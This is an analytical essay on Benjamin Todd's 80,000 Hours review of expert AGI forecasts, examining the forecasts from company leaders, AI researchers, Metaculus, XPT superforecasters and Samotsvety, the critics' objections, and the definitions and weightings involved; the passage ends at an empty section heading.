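# Benjamin Todd's review of expert forecasts of AGI, and its critics

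## The review and the five forecasts it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches people across most mental work. No one knows when or whether it will arrive, but governments, companies and people choosing a career have to plan for it, and many look to expert forecasts. On 21 March 2025 Benjamin Todd published a short guide to those forecasts, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, on the website of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit he co-founded that advises people on careers addressing large global problems. Todd (2025) compared forecasts from five groups: leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead), and a forecasting team called Samotsvety. The current version on the site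 is titled *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Todd wrote for readers outside the field. He begins by saying that it would be great if experts could tell a non-expert when to expect AGI, but that there are only groups of experts "with different weaknesses". Some of his readers have a practical decision to make. *Why AGI could be here soon*, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' career guide, encourages people to change career, donate or get ready to switch. The organisation's mailing list has more than 500,000 subscribers.

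Todd makes his main case for AGI by 2030 in a longer article that the review supports, *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), which came out two weeks after the review. In it he works "bottom up", as he prefers to, by looking at what drives AI progress and asking how long each driver can continue. He expects growth in computing power and in the research workforce to hit bottlenecks around 2030, which would mean that either transformative AI emerges by about then or progress slows considerably. In the review, he tries only to find out whether people with some claim to expertise think such a date is possible.

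### How to read a timeline

A forecaster's timeline usually spreads probability over many years. Readers can pick a year and see how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is by then, or pick a probability and see which year reaches it. The median date is the year that reaches 50%. Todd's summary table uses the 25% date, which comes earlier. A forecaster whose 25% date is 2030 sees a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

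A forecaster can consistently think that AGI might be very near and that it might be a century away, so a single date can leave out much of a forecast. The answers that Samotsvety (2023) published for eight of its forecasters show this. Two of the eight have the same median date, 2037, but one reaches 90% in 2075 and the other in 2250. Two more have no 90% date because they leave a 10% to 20% chance that AGI never comes, mainly because of other catastrophes. Averaged over the group, the 10% date is 2026, the median date is 2041 and the 90% date is 2164, so it takes 15 years to get from 10% to 50% and another 123 to reach 90%.

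In Todd's table, three of the five groups have 25% dates before 2030, and a fourth has one in about 2032. The four groups with median dates all have them after 2030: 2031 for Metaculus (as of December 2024), 2041 for Samotsvety, 2047 for the researchers and 2060 for the superforecasters. The 25% date is reasonable for judging whether AGI soon is a serious possibility, but a reader who mistakes it for the date when experts expect AGI will think they expect it sooner than they do, by fifteen years in the researchers' case.

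### The five groups

Nobody polled the company leaders, so Todd relies on their public remarks, which in January 2025 put AGI two to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said three to five, down from ten the previous autumn. Todd's figure of a 25% chance by 2026 is the least well supported in the table, and he does not explain how he gets it from remarks like these. Two to five years from January 2025 is 2027 to 2030, so the figure makes sense only if the leaders were giving their middle estimates and a quarter of the probability falls before those dates.

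The researchers' figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, whose 2,778 participants had all published in one of six leading AI research venues in the previous year. No one answered every question, and 1,714 people answered the one Todd uses, about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey gave half the participants three years and asked for the probability of reaching this point by each, and gave the other half three probabilities and asked for the years. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in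 2047, and Todd puts its 25% point at about 2032. He calls these figures the "median estimate", which is slightly inaccurate because 2047 is the year the average curve crosses 50%, and the median respondent may have given a different date.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one community estimate. Users stake no money and can revise their forecasts at any time. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020. Todd took his figures from December 2024, when the community gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By February 2025, with 1,499 people forecasting, the 25% date had moved to October 2026 and the median date to April 2030, so Todd's figures were already slightly out of date when he published them.

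The superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, and competed for prizes by writing persuasive reasons. For questions that would take decades to resolve, such as those about 2060, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of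 the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%.

Only 32 to 34 of the superforecasters answered the question about advanced AI. Their median date was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. Todd gives 2047 as the date for a 25% chance, which is close to a linear interpolation between the 5% and 50% dates. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Samotsvety began when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and a colleague started predicting as a team on a forecasting platform, and it grew by invitation. In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 32%, the average of eleven members' forecasts. Eight members met again on 21 January 2023 because the research group Epoch AI wanted new numbers for a review of timelines. They defined AGI by a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from well-informed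 people. Their forecasts averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The group now gave the next seven years about the same probability it had given the next twenty in September.

Todd reports a 28% chance by 2030 for this forecast, but the team's own average is 31%. The lower figure matches the one in Epoch AI's review, which used the same eight sets of answers but fitted a curve to each and combined the curves with a different average, the geometric mean of the odds. Epoch's method also moves the median date from 2041 to 2043. The difference doesn't undermine Todd's table, because a straight line between the team's own averages, 10% in 2026 and 31% in 2030, reaches 25% at about 2029, the date he infers.

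### The table and the three conclusions

Todd's table, with his comments shortened, runs as follows.

| Group and date of forecast | 25% date | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Best view of the next generation of AI; most accurate about recent progress | Selection bias; reasons to hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection bias | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already proved wrong; would probably give earlier dates in 2025 |
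| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasting; interested in AI | Apparently selected for that interest; near-term skill may not carry over |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasting | Know less about AI; some forecasts already proved wrong; answered before the 2023 boom; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Extremely good track record; know more about AI | The XPT group's weaknesses, plus stronger selection for thinking AI important |

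In his table, Todd lists Samotsvety's weaknesses as "Same as above". Taken literally, this would mean that the team knows little about AI, but in the neighbouring cell he credits it with knowing more. He also gives the three forecasting groups a single definition of AGI, although they answered different questions.

Todd draws three conclusions from these forecasts. Every group now expects AGI sooner than it did a few years ago. An arrival before 2030 "seems within the range of expert opinion", though many experts reject it. None of the forecasts seems especially reliable, so he concludes that expert opinion "can neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon".

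Todd's claim that every group has shortened its estimates goes further than his evidence. It holds for the company leaders, Metaculus (since 2020) and Samotsvety. The researchers' headline date also moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, but their estimates for specific tasks moved much less. Todd writes that most of these estimates "declined significantly", but Grace and colleagues count 21 of 32 that moved earlier and 11 that moved later, with an average shift of one year. The review includes only one estimate from the XPT superforecasters, made in 2022, so it cannot show whether their forecasts changed.

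The claim about the range of opinion is safer, partly because it is modest. The groups' 25% dates run from 2026 to 2047, so many dates fall within the range. Todd argues that disagreement among experts is no reason to relax. If 30% of experts say an aeroplane is going to explode and 70% say it will be fine, he says, a passenger should treat the danger as real. The comparison is a little loose, because a group that gives AGI a 25% chance by some year is not the same as a group in which a quarter of the members are sure of it. The researchers' average curve could come from either. But for a passenger who can't tell which experts are right, the risk may be about the same in both cases.

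### Later versions of the text

80,000 Hours has revised the article at least twice. An intermediate version of *Shrinking AGI timelines* kept the Metaculus figures from December 2024 but added a sentence about AI 2027, a project that forecasts near-term AI progress. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, worked on the project, which gave roughly a 25% chance that "superhuman coders" would arrive in 2027. This forecast is separate from Samotsvety's and concerns programming rather than AGI, but the sentence appears under the Samotsvety heading, where a hurried reader could mistake it for an update of the team's forecast.

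The other revision updated the text on Metaculus to February 2026. The community then gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and Todd acknowledges that both dates had moved back two years "in the last year". That is right if one starts from his December 2024 figures, but the shift is nearer three years if one starts from the February 2025 reading, which is exactly a year earlier. From either starting point, the community's expected wait for AGI had grown. The median date was about six years away in December 2024 and about seven years away in February 2026.

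The rest of the article was not updated to match. The table still gives 2027 as the 25% date for Metaculus, labelled January 2025, which is two years earlier than the date in the text. A caption still describes the Metaculus estimate as falling from fifty years to five, and calls it a mean where the text calls it a median. The XPT superforecasters' 25% date is 2047 in the table and 2048 in the text, a trivial difference. The old Metaculus row matters more because it omits the one reversal that Todd reports, and the summary at the top still states only that every group has shortened its estimates. The reversal may not have lasted. A later Metaculus estimate, undated but shown beside a link to an article of 10 November 2026, is April 2030.

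## Whose forecasts should count

In his review on the 80,000 Hours website, Todd gives all five groups "some weight", but he doesn't say how much each gets. He concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility and that many experts expect a much longer wait. The case for giving every group some weight is that each lacks something that another has. Anyone who relied on one group alone would have to be confident that its weakness doesn't matter.

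Critics think some of the groups deserve almost no weight. Many of these critics were responding to the companion article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, which covers the same forecasts more briefly. Todd also posted that article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and most of the exchanges below are from the comments there.

### The aeroplane argument

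Todd's comparison with an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode is an argument about what to do when experts disagree. It works because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A passenger who gets off needlessly loses a day and the price of a ticket, while one who wrongly stays on loses her life. If a passenger values her life at a million times what she would lose by missing the flight, she should get off if the chance of an explosion is above one in a million, and she needn't decide whether the worried experts are likely to be right.

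For the same reason, the argument doesn't settle the probability of an explosion. She may put it near 30% if she thinks both camps have equally good evidence. She might go down to 1% if she learns that the worried experts all sell parachutes, or up to 90% if they are the only ones who have inspected the engine, but she gets off in every case. To turn a share of experts into a probability, she has to assume how much each side knows, and Todd and his critics disagree about that assumption.

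People also have to give up more to prepare for AGI than to walk off a plane. A reader who changes career gives up other work, and a government that prepares for AGI has less to spend elsewhere. For choices like these, it can matter a good deal whether the chance is 8% or 32%. Todd is right that expert disagreement doesn't mean nothing needs doing, and that would be true even at 8%, but his argument doesn't establish how much to do.

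### Company leaders and their motives

*The case for AGI by 2030* opens with remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and several readers thought this was a poor way to start. One called company heads "outrageously motivated" to give the earliest dates they can, because they are competing for investment. This reader wrote that nobody takes tobacco executives very seriously on the safety of tobacco, and that an executive's intelligence can't outweigh the incentive.

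Todd replied that the tobacco comparison is about harm, while the AI forecasts are about capabilities. He thought it would be reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. Another reader pointed out that car makers would also have reasons to exaggerate, since governments might subsidise the industry if they expected faster cars. Todd partly conceded, saying that he would neither defer to the leaders nor ignore them, and that his argument didn't rest on their forecasts.

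In other discussions on the forum, people have made a fuller case for listening to the companies. They say the companies are at the cutting edge, have persuaded outsiders to risk money, and will eventually lose credibility if they promise too much. But lowering expectations could hurt some companies sooner. OpenAI might go bankrupt if investors stopped expecting AGI, and even Google's share price could suffer if its leaders said that AGI wasn't coming. If leaders would say that AGI is near whether or not they believed it, their saying so should hardly change an outsider's mind.

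The revenue projections companies give investors might be a better guide. One commenter noted that OpenAI projected revenue of about $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029, less than half of Microsoft's annual revenue at the time, and expected something "far scarier" from a world with AGI by 2027. Todd answered that revenue lags behind capabilities, and that a company might use its computing power for AI research before selling much more to customers. He admitted that the 2029 figure was harder to reconcile with AGI arriving soon, and guessed that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher one. A critic asked whether this meant OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it implied otherwise. Todd said that he didn't especially trust either claim, and that companies were most worth hearing on specific capabilities due in the next two or three years. That is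 a sensible position, but his table uses company leaders' forecasts to date AGI rather than to predict those capabilities.

A reader who judges forecasters by their motives has to consider Todd's too. He told one commenter that, in his experience, nothing makes people take AI risk more seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon, but that he still thought it better to be open about his real views than to manage the message. When another reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, Todd replied that his investments already left him heavily exposed to short timelines. The investments suggest that he believes what he writes, but they also give him a stake in the outcome.

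### Whether Amodei's date kept receding

One commenter accused Amodei, more specifically, of pushing back his forecast. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and in early 2025 he still put it two to three years away. The commenter compared him with Elon Musk, who promised fully self-driving cars within about a year in almost every year from 2015 to 2025, and suspected technology executives of keeping the predicted breakthrough a constant number of years away.

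Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours went back to Amodei's original wording. Patel had asked when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said that it depended on the threshold, and that a model which seemed like a "generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years. In February 2025 he wrote that AI would be like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Fenwick thought it reasonable to give different dates for different thresholds, and noted that the dates overlapped. The commenter saw no real difference between a well-educated human and a highly intelligent one, and said that Amodei had never explained it. The reply was that doing original scientific research is different from talking like a clever person.

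Fenwick's reading fits the wording better. Even if the two statements are a single prediction, it slipped by less than the year and a half between the statements. The first window runs from August 2025 to August 2026 and the second covers 2026 and 2027, so the start moved by about five months and the end by about sixteen. Two statements are also too few to establish a habit.

The commenter had still found a real problem. Amodei's January 2025 estimate of two to three years was for "powerful capabilities", a third description. If a forecaster describes what they are predicting differently each time, nobody can check whether the predicted date has changed. Todd's table lists the leaders' definition of AGI as "unclear", which is a reason to give their forecasts less weight even if they are honest.

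### The charge of picking experts

When commenters cited the AI researchers and the XPT superforecasters against him, Todd discounted both. He said the superforecasters had answered before ChatGPT and didn't seem to know much about AI, and he saw forecasting as a very different skill from publishing AI papers. A commenter asked why he had then quoted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who aren't known as forecasters either, and accused him of playing down expert opinion when it challenged his thesis and playing it up when it supported him.

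The charge doesn't fit the review very well. Todd's table lists a lack of forecasting expertise as a weakness of both the leaders and the researchers, and he begins his section on the leaders by saying that their view is easy to dismiss. The charge better fits the companion article, although Todd said that he had quoted the executives there as people whose claims needed checking. It also fits some of his comments. When a critic cited the researchers' median date of 2116 for automating every job, Todd replied that the same researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2032. Elsewhere in the thread he said that he didn't give the survey much weight. He may only have meant that anyone who trusts the survey should read all of it, but a suspicious reader would notice that he cited the earlier date.

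Fenwick had a better reason for discounting the XPT superforecasters. In March 2022 the Metaculus median date was between 2056 and 2058, close to the 2060 that the superforecasters gave later that year. If the two groups roughly agreed in 2022, most of the twenty-year gap between them in Todd's table comes from when they answered, and is weak evidence about which group forecasts better. The comparison isn't exact, because the Metaculus estimate may have moved before the tournament closed in October. The choice of group also mattered, since the tournament's subject experts gave a median date of 2046, fourteen years earlier than the superforecasters.

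The commenter who accused Todd of picking experts also wanted people to stop citing Metaculus, arguing that its users can't make money from their forecasts, so one might as well survey a Reddit forum about the singularity. Part of the answer is in Todd's review, where he notes that Metaculus's combined forecasts have worked well for near-term political and economic events. Money might not help much with AGI forecasts anyway, because a bettor who correctly expects AGI in 2060 has to wait decades to be paid.

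Selection is the more serious complaint, and Todd accepts it for both Metaculus and Samotsvety, though he also counts Samotsvety's knowledge of AI as a strength. It is hard to find forecasters who have that knowledge without the selection effect. Sceptics will say that people study AGI because they already expect it, while believers will say that the research convinced them, and the forecasts would look the same in either case.

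### Deferring to the majority

The writer of a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum takes a more radical position, that all AGI forecasts are guesses and deserve extreme scepticism. Since people defer to them anyway, the writer wants those people to know whom they are deferring to. A guess that AGI will come shockingly soon is more interesting than a guess that it will come in the 2100s, so people repeat it more often, and someone whose friends all worry about AI will hear it more often still. To correct for this, the writer sets out the researchers' survey, the XPT results and a 2022 forecast by Good Judgment's superforecasters, who gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The writer asks why anyone would trust a minority of experts, or bloggers with no expertise, over the majority.

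The warning about repetition is good, but the advice to follow the majority is harder to apply, because the majority depends on whether one counts people or groups. If one counts people, the 1,714 researchers who answered the relevant question and the more than 1,500 forecasters on Metaculus far outnumber the 33 or so superforecasters and the eight members of Samotsvety. If one counts groups, three of Todd's five have 25% dates before 2030. Deferring to the researchers doesn't make AGI soon look like a fringe idea, since their average curve reaches 25% in about 2032. It does count against treating 2030 as the most likely date, which Todd's review doesn't do.

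The forum writer guesses that AGI has well under a 0.1% chance of arriving before 2033, and Yarrow Bouchard (2025) gives the same odds in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. The forum writer reasons that AGI needs advances in fundamental science, and that no science has ever gone from its first confused stage to mature engineering in as little as seven years. That is a real argument, but it seems inconsistent with the claim that everyone is guessing. Someone who thinks nobody can tell when AGI will come shouldn't be 99.9% sure that it won't come in the next seven years. Even the XPT superforecasters, the most sceptical group in Todd's table, gave it a 1% chance by 2030.

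Sceptics also cite a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) reports that around three quarters of experts don't think scaling up large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will lead to AGI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites the same figure, alongside signs that AI companies are struggling to make a profit.

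In reply, one commenter pointed out that most experts could answer "unlikely" and still see a chance of 10% or more. The commenter thought that would be enough to justify what the effective altruism movement devotes to AI, put at a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. The first point is right, but the result is reported in words rather than probabilities, and one person's "very unlikely" could mean one in a thousand. The result also concerns a method rather than a date, so an expert who expects AGI in 2035 from some new idea could answer "unlikely", and so could one who expects it in 2150. The survey is most relevant to arguments like Todd's, which project current trends forward. Even there, it is unclear whether respondents counted newer techniques, such as training models to reason, as part of scaling.

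Like the aeroplane argument, a 10% chance alone doesn't decide what anyone should do, because that also depends on what they would have to give up to prepare and whether preparing would help.

### Who answered the researchers' survey

Deferring to AI researchers makes sense only if the survey's respondents are representative of them. Some critics suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Katja Grace responds to them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Her team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for in the six publication venues, and 15% took part. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it also suggested that one should expect about 10% from a mailing list as long as hers. A recent survey of AI researchers that used similar methods got 4%.

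Grace's team described the survey's topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They paid participants and sent many reminders to bring in people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the survey's content.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as among everyone else. This is her best evidence, but it concerns extinction rather than the date of AGI.

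She also found that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and that those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Correcting for this alone would have made the survey's date slightly earlier. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so the effect on the results is small.

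The answers make a good case that the survey measures what AI researchers think. That doesn't mean researchers can forecast AI well, and Grace calls their predictions inconsistent and unreliable and says to treat them as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth asking because policy decisions are bets on the future, whether or not anyone admits it, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

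Wording can also affect the results of a survey with a good sample. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* looked into both Grace's survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, and came to think that results are extremely sensitive to survey design.

### How much the weights matter

Todd doesn't state how he weights the groups, so readers can't tell how far his conclusion depends on the weights. The XPT superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, and Todd's figure for Samotsvety is 28%. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, and a straight line between those points gives about 44% for 2030. With 80% of the weight on XPT and 10% on each of the others, a rough weighted average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 28 + 0.1 × 44, or about 8%.

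| Weight on XPT | Weight on Samotsvety | Weight on Metaculus | Combined chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 24% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 32% |

This is only an illustration, which averages forecasts of different events made at different times. Its XPT figure comes from a different question from the one behind the superforecasters' 2060 date, and it leaves out the company leaders and the researchers. But a sensible person could choose any of these weightings. Someone who distrusts enthusiasts might choose the second, and someone who thinks forecasts from before ChatGPT are out of date might choose the third. Their estimates would differ by a factor of four even if they agreed about AI itself. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they give two thirds of the total weight to groups with a strong interest in AI.

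Getting the answer close to zero is much harder. In the 8% case, the superforecasters have four fifths of the weight but contribute less than one percentage point, and the other two groups contribute the rest. To bring the total down to 2%, a reader would have to give Samotsvety and Metaculus a combined weight of about 3%, and so be almost certain that neither group knows anything the superforecasters don't.

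## Whether the groups were forecasting the same event

Todd's table can rank the groups only if they forecast the same event, or events likely to arrive at about the same time. The 80,000 Hours review gives one definition for its three forecasting groups, with four parts including robotics, but only the Metaculus forecasters used it.

### The Metaculus criteria

Metaculus users forecast the date when someone publicly describes a single AI system that meets four criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, lists them:

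1. The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask hard questions to expose the machine, and participants can send text, images and audio.
2. It has general robotic abilities. With a suitable body and written instructions, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
3. On a set of questions from many fields compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it gets at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average.
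4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, counting only its first answer.

It must also be one system rather than four specialised programs bundled together, so it should be able to explain its answers or talk about the car while building the car. The question closes when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it can do all this, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it can.

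Todd himself thinks the definition is poor. He calls it too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do remote work or help with research well before it could build the car. He also calls it too lax because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or produce new scientific ideas. For a reader who cares about office work and research, the robotics test makes the forecast date too late and the missing tests make it too early, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

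80,000 Hours used the same forecast in a post about its strategy, and a commenter named David objected. David pointed out that none of the criteria involves work lasting days or weeks, or learning a new task as quickly as a person does, and that AI models seemed weak at both. David thought it was a lot to assume that any system that met the criteria would be AGI, or a year or two away from it, though it might be true.

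One of the post's authors agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI, and said it was there mainly to show how far timelines had shortened. The organisation's staff mostly use Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, which is a system that does as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. When someone asked for a better forecast to show newcomers, one person suggested a report they hadn't read, and nobody suggested another.

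The defence is reasonable up to a point, because if the wording stays fixed, a large drop means forecasters changed their minds about something. But a system has to meet all four criteria, so the forecast depends on whichever one proves hardest. Someone is mostly forecasting robotics if they think that is the model car, or conversation if they think it is the Turing test, and neither is the same as forecasting an AI that can hold down a job.

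### The supposedly shared definition

The XPT question about "advanced AI" overlaps with the Metaculus one. Hadshar reports that it also required a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields and solve interview-level APPS problems. The system had to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play, rather than build a model car. Hadshar ranks the XPT question as less demanding than the Metaculus question in Todd's table, but more demanding than a separate Metaculus question about "weak" AGI.

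Todd's label therefore makes the superforecasters look less sceptical than they were. Their median date for the easier event was 2060, so their median for the harder one, if consistent, would have been 2060 or later.

Hadshar's figures also weaken Cody Fenwick's suggestion that the superforecasters and Metaculus differed mainly in when they answered. By the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median had already fallen to 2040 for the stricter question and was 2028 for the weak one. Metaculus users would presumably have placed the XPT event between those dates, at least twenty years earlier than the superforecasters did on the same day.

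Samotsvety used only a Turing test, but with tougher human opponents, who answer knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a third of these people. The team knew that judges might still recognize a machine long after it had become very capable and valuable, so it told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition. This avoided arguments over edge cases, but each of the eight forecasters had to decide what the spirit of the definition was.

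A commenter on Samotsvety's forecast thought the definition could fail in the other direction too. A machine might pass the test but have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than the workers it would replace. The commenter wanted forecasts of economic growth as well.

It is hard to say whether Samotsvety's event would come before or after the Metaculus one. Samotsvety's definition leaves out robotics, which makes it easier to meet, but gives the human opponents access to experts, which makes it harder.

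### One group, several dates

The XPT superforecasters answered several questions about powerful AI, and Hadshar compares the results. One question was when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. Others were part of a survey after the tournament.

| Event | Median answer | Superforecasters answering |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI", as defined for the tournament | 50% by 2060 | 32–34 |
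| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 27–32 |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 78 |
| World output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 | 78 |

A curve fitted to the Bostrom answers reaches 50% in 2081, a date one commenter on Todd's companion article cited against him. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 answers gives a similar date, 2077, and puts the chance by 2070 at about 42%. That is three times the chance the superforecasters gave to AI that can replace human labour by the same year.

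Wording may not explain all of this. The later survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion between forecasters. More than half of its 78 superforecasters hadn't answered the tournament's questions about advanced AI or Bostrom. Hadshar found that the tournament answers of those who took part in both were almost identical to the whole group's. The forty-odd who hadn't answered those questions could still have been more sceptical.

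But the later survey also has inconsistencies between answers from the same sample. Its superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100, although an event can't become less likely when it has thirty more years to happen. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, or by the end of 2072.

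The tournament's AI experts were no more consistent. Their median date for advanced AI was 2046, yet they gave only a 20% chance that AI could replace human labour by 2070. Only nine experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only 23 answered the one about labour.

Todd took the superforecasters' 25% date, 2047, from the question about advanced AI. The Bostrom question would have given him about 2054, and the one about replacing human labour would have given him a date after 2070.

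### All tasks and all occupations

The researchers' survey contains an even larger gap. The 2047 date comes from its question about every task. Grace and colleagues also asked 774 people when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the average curve for that question reaches 50% in 2116. Differences between the people answering are unlikely to have caused the gap, because the survey assigned questions at random.

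Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the survey's three rounds, the date for occupations has been 69 to 104 years later.

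Todd offers two explanations in the 80,000 Hours review. Respondents may have pictured a world where machines are better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought carefully. The instruction about human advantages should have ruled out jobs like the priesthood. Grace's team also asked the people answering about occupations to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Most of these look like jobs respondents thought were difficult, rather than jobs where customers would insist on a human.

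Todd also argues that the tasks question is more useful for judging when AI might speed up research. But the survey asked about the occupation of AI researcher, and Todd reports a median answer of a 5% chance by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with a 25% chance by about 2032 that machines can do every task, including research, even though the 25% comes from an average curve rather than a median.

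Some critics of short timelines take the gap as evidence that surveys like this one can't be trusted. One noted that a seemingly subtle difference in wording moved the date by 69 years, and used this to criticise the framing of a later survey. Another wrote that automating all tasks logically implies automating all occupations, but that the respondents evidently hadn't understood it that way. This criticism applies to both dates, so someone who quotes 2116 against Todd has no better reason to trust that answer than Todd has to trust 2047.

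Grace and her co-authors say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that could be automated. In the January 2024 version of the paper, Grace and her co-authors also suggested that people might think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or might have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

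The earlier questions seem a more likely cause than fear of disruption, which would have to be severe to move the date by 69 years. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably still have it in mind when asked about all jobs. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the sample about all occupations without asking the earlier questions first.

The format of the answer also affects forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. On the tasks question, forecasts from people who supplied years reached 50% after 17 years, or about 2040, while forecasts from those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057.

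### Todd's figure of 2079

Todd writes that the researchers gave a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079, which doesn't match the survey paper's average curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and found that the survey paper's own method gives 20% by 2051. The survey paper gives 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points reaches 20% in about 2057. Todd's date is more than twenty years too late on either calculation.

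He may have been looking at the median respondent instead. Among people who supplied years, the median answer was a 10% chance after 40 years (2063) and a 50% chance after 70 years (2093). Among those who supplied probabilities, it was a 10% chance within 50 years (2073). Those figures would make 2079 a plausible date for a 20% chance. But Todd's dates for tasks come from the average curve, and comparing them with a median exaggerates the gap. The average curves reach 20% in 2031 for tasks and 2051 for occupations, a gap of twenty years. If this is a mistake, it works against Todd's case, because it makes the researchers look more sceptical.

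Adamczewski also found that few researchers hold a view close to the average on the occupations question, because their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. He found that the tasks result has been reported far more widely than the occupations result, and recommends combining the two. Using medians, he gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which would move the researchers' 25% date in Todd's table from about 2032 to around 2050. However, he has very little confidence that medians are better than averages here, and the choice has a large effect on the result.

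### Which comparisons hold up

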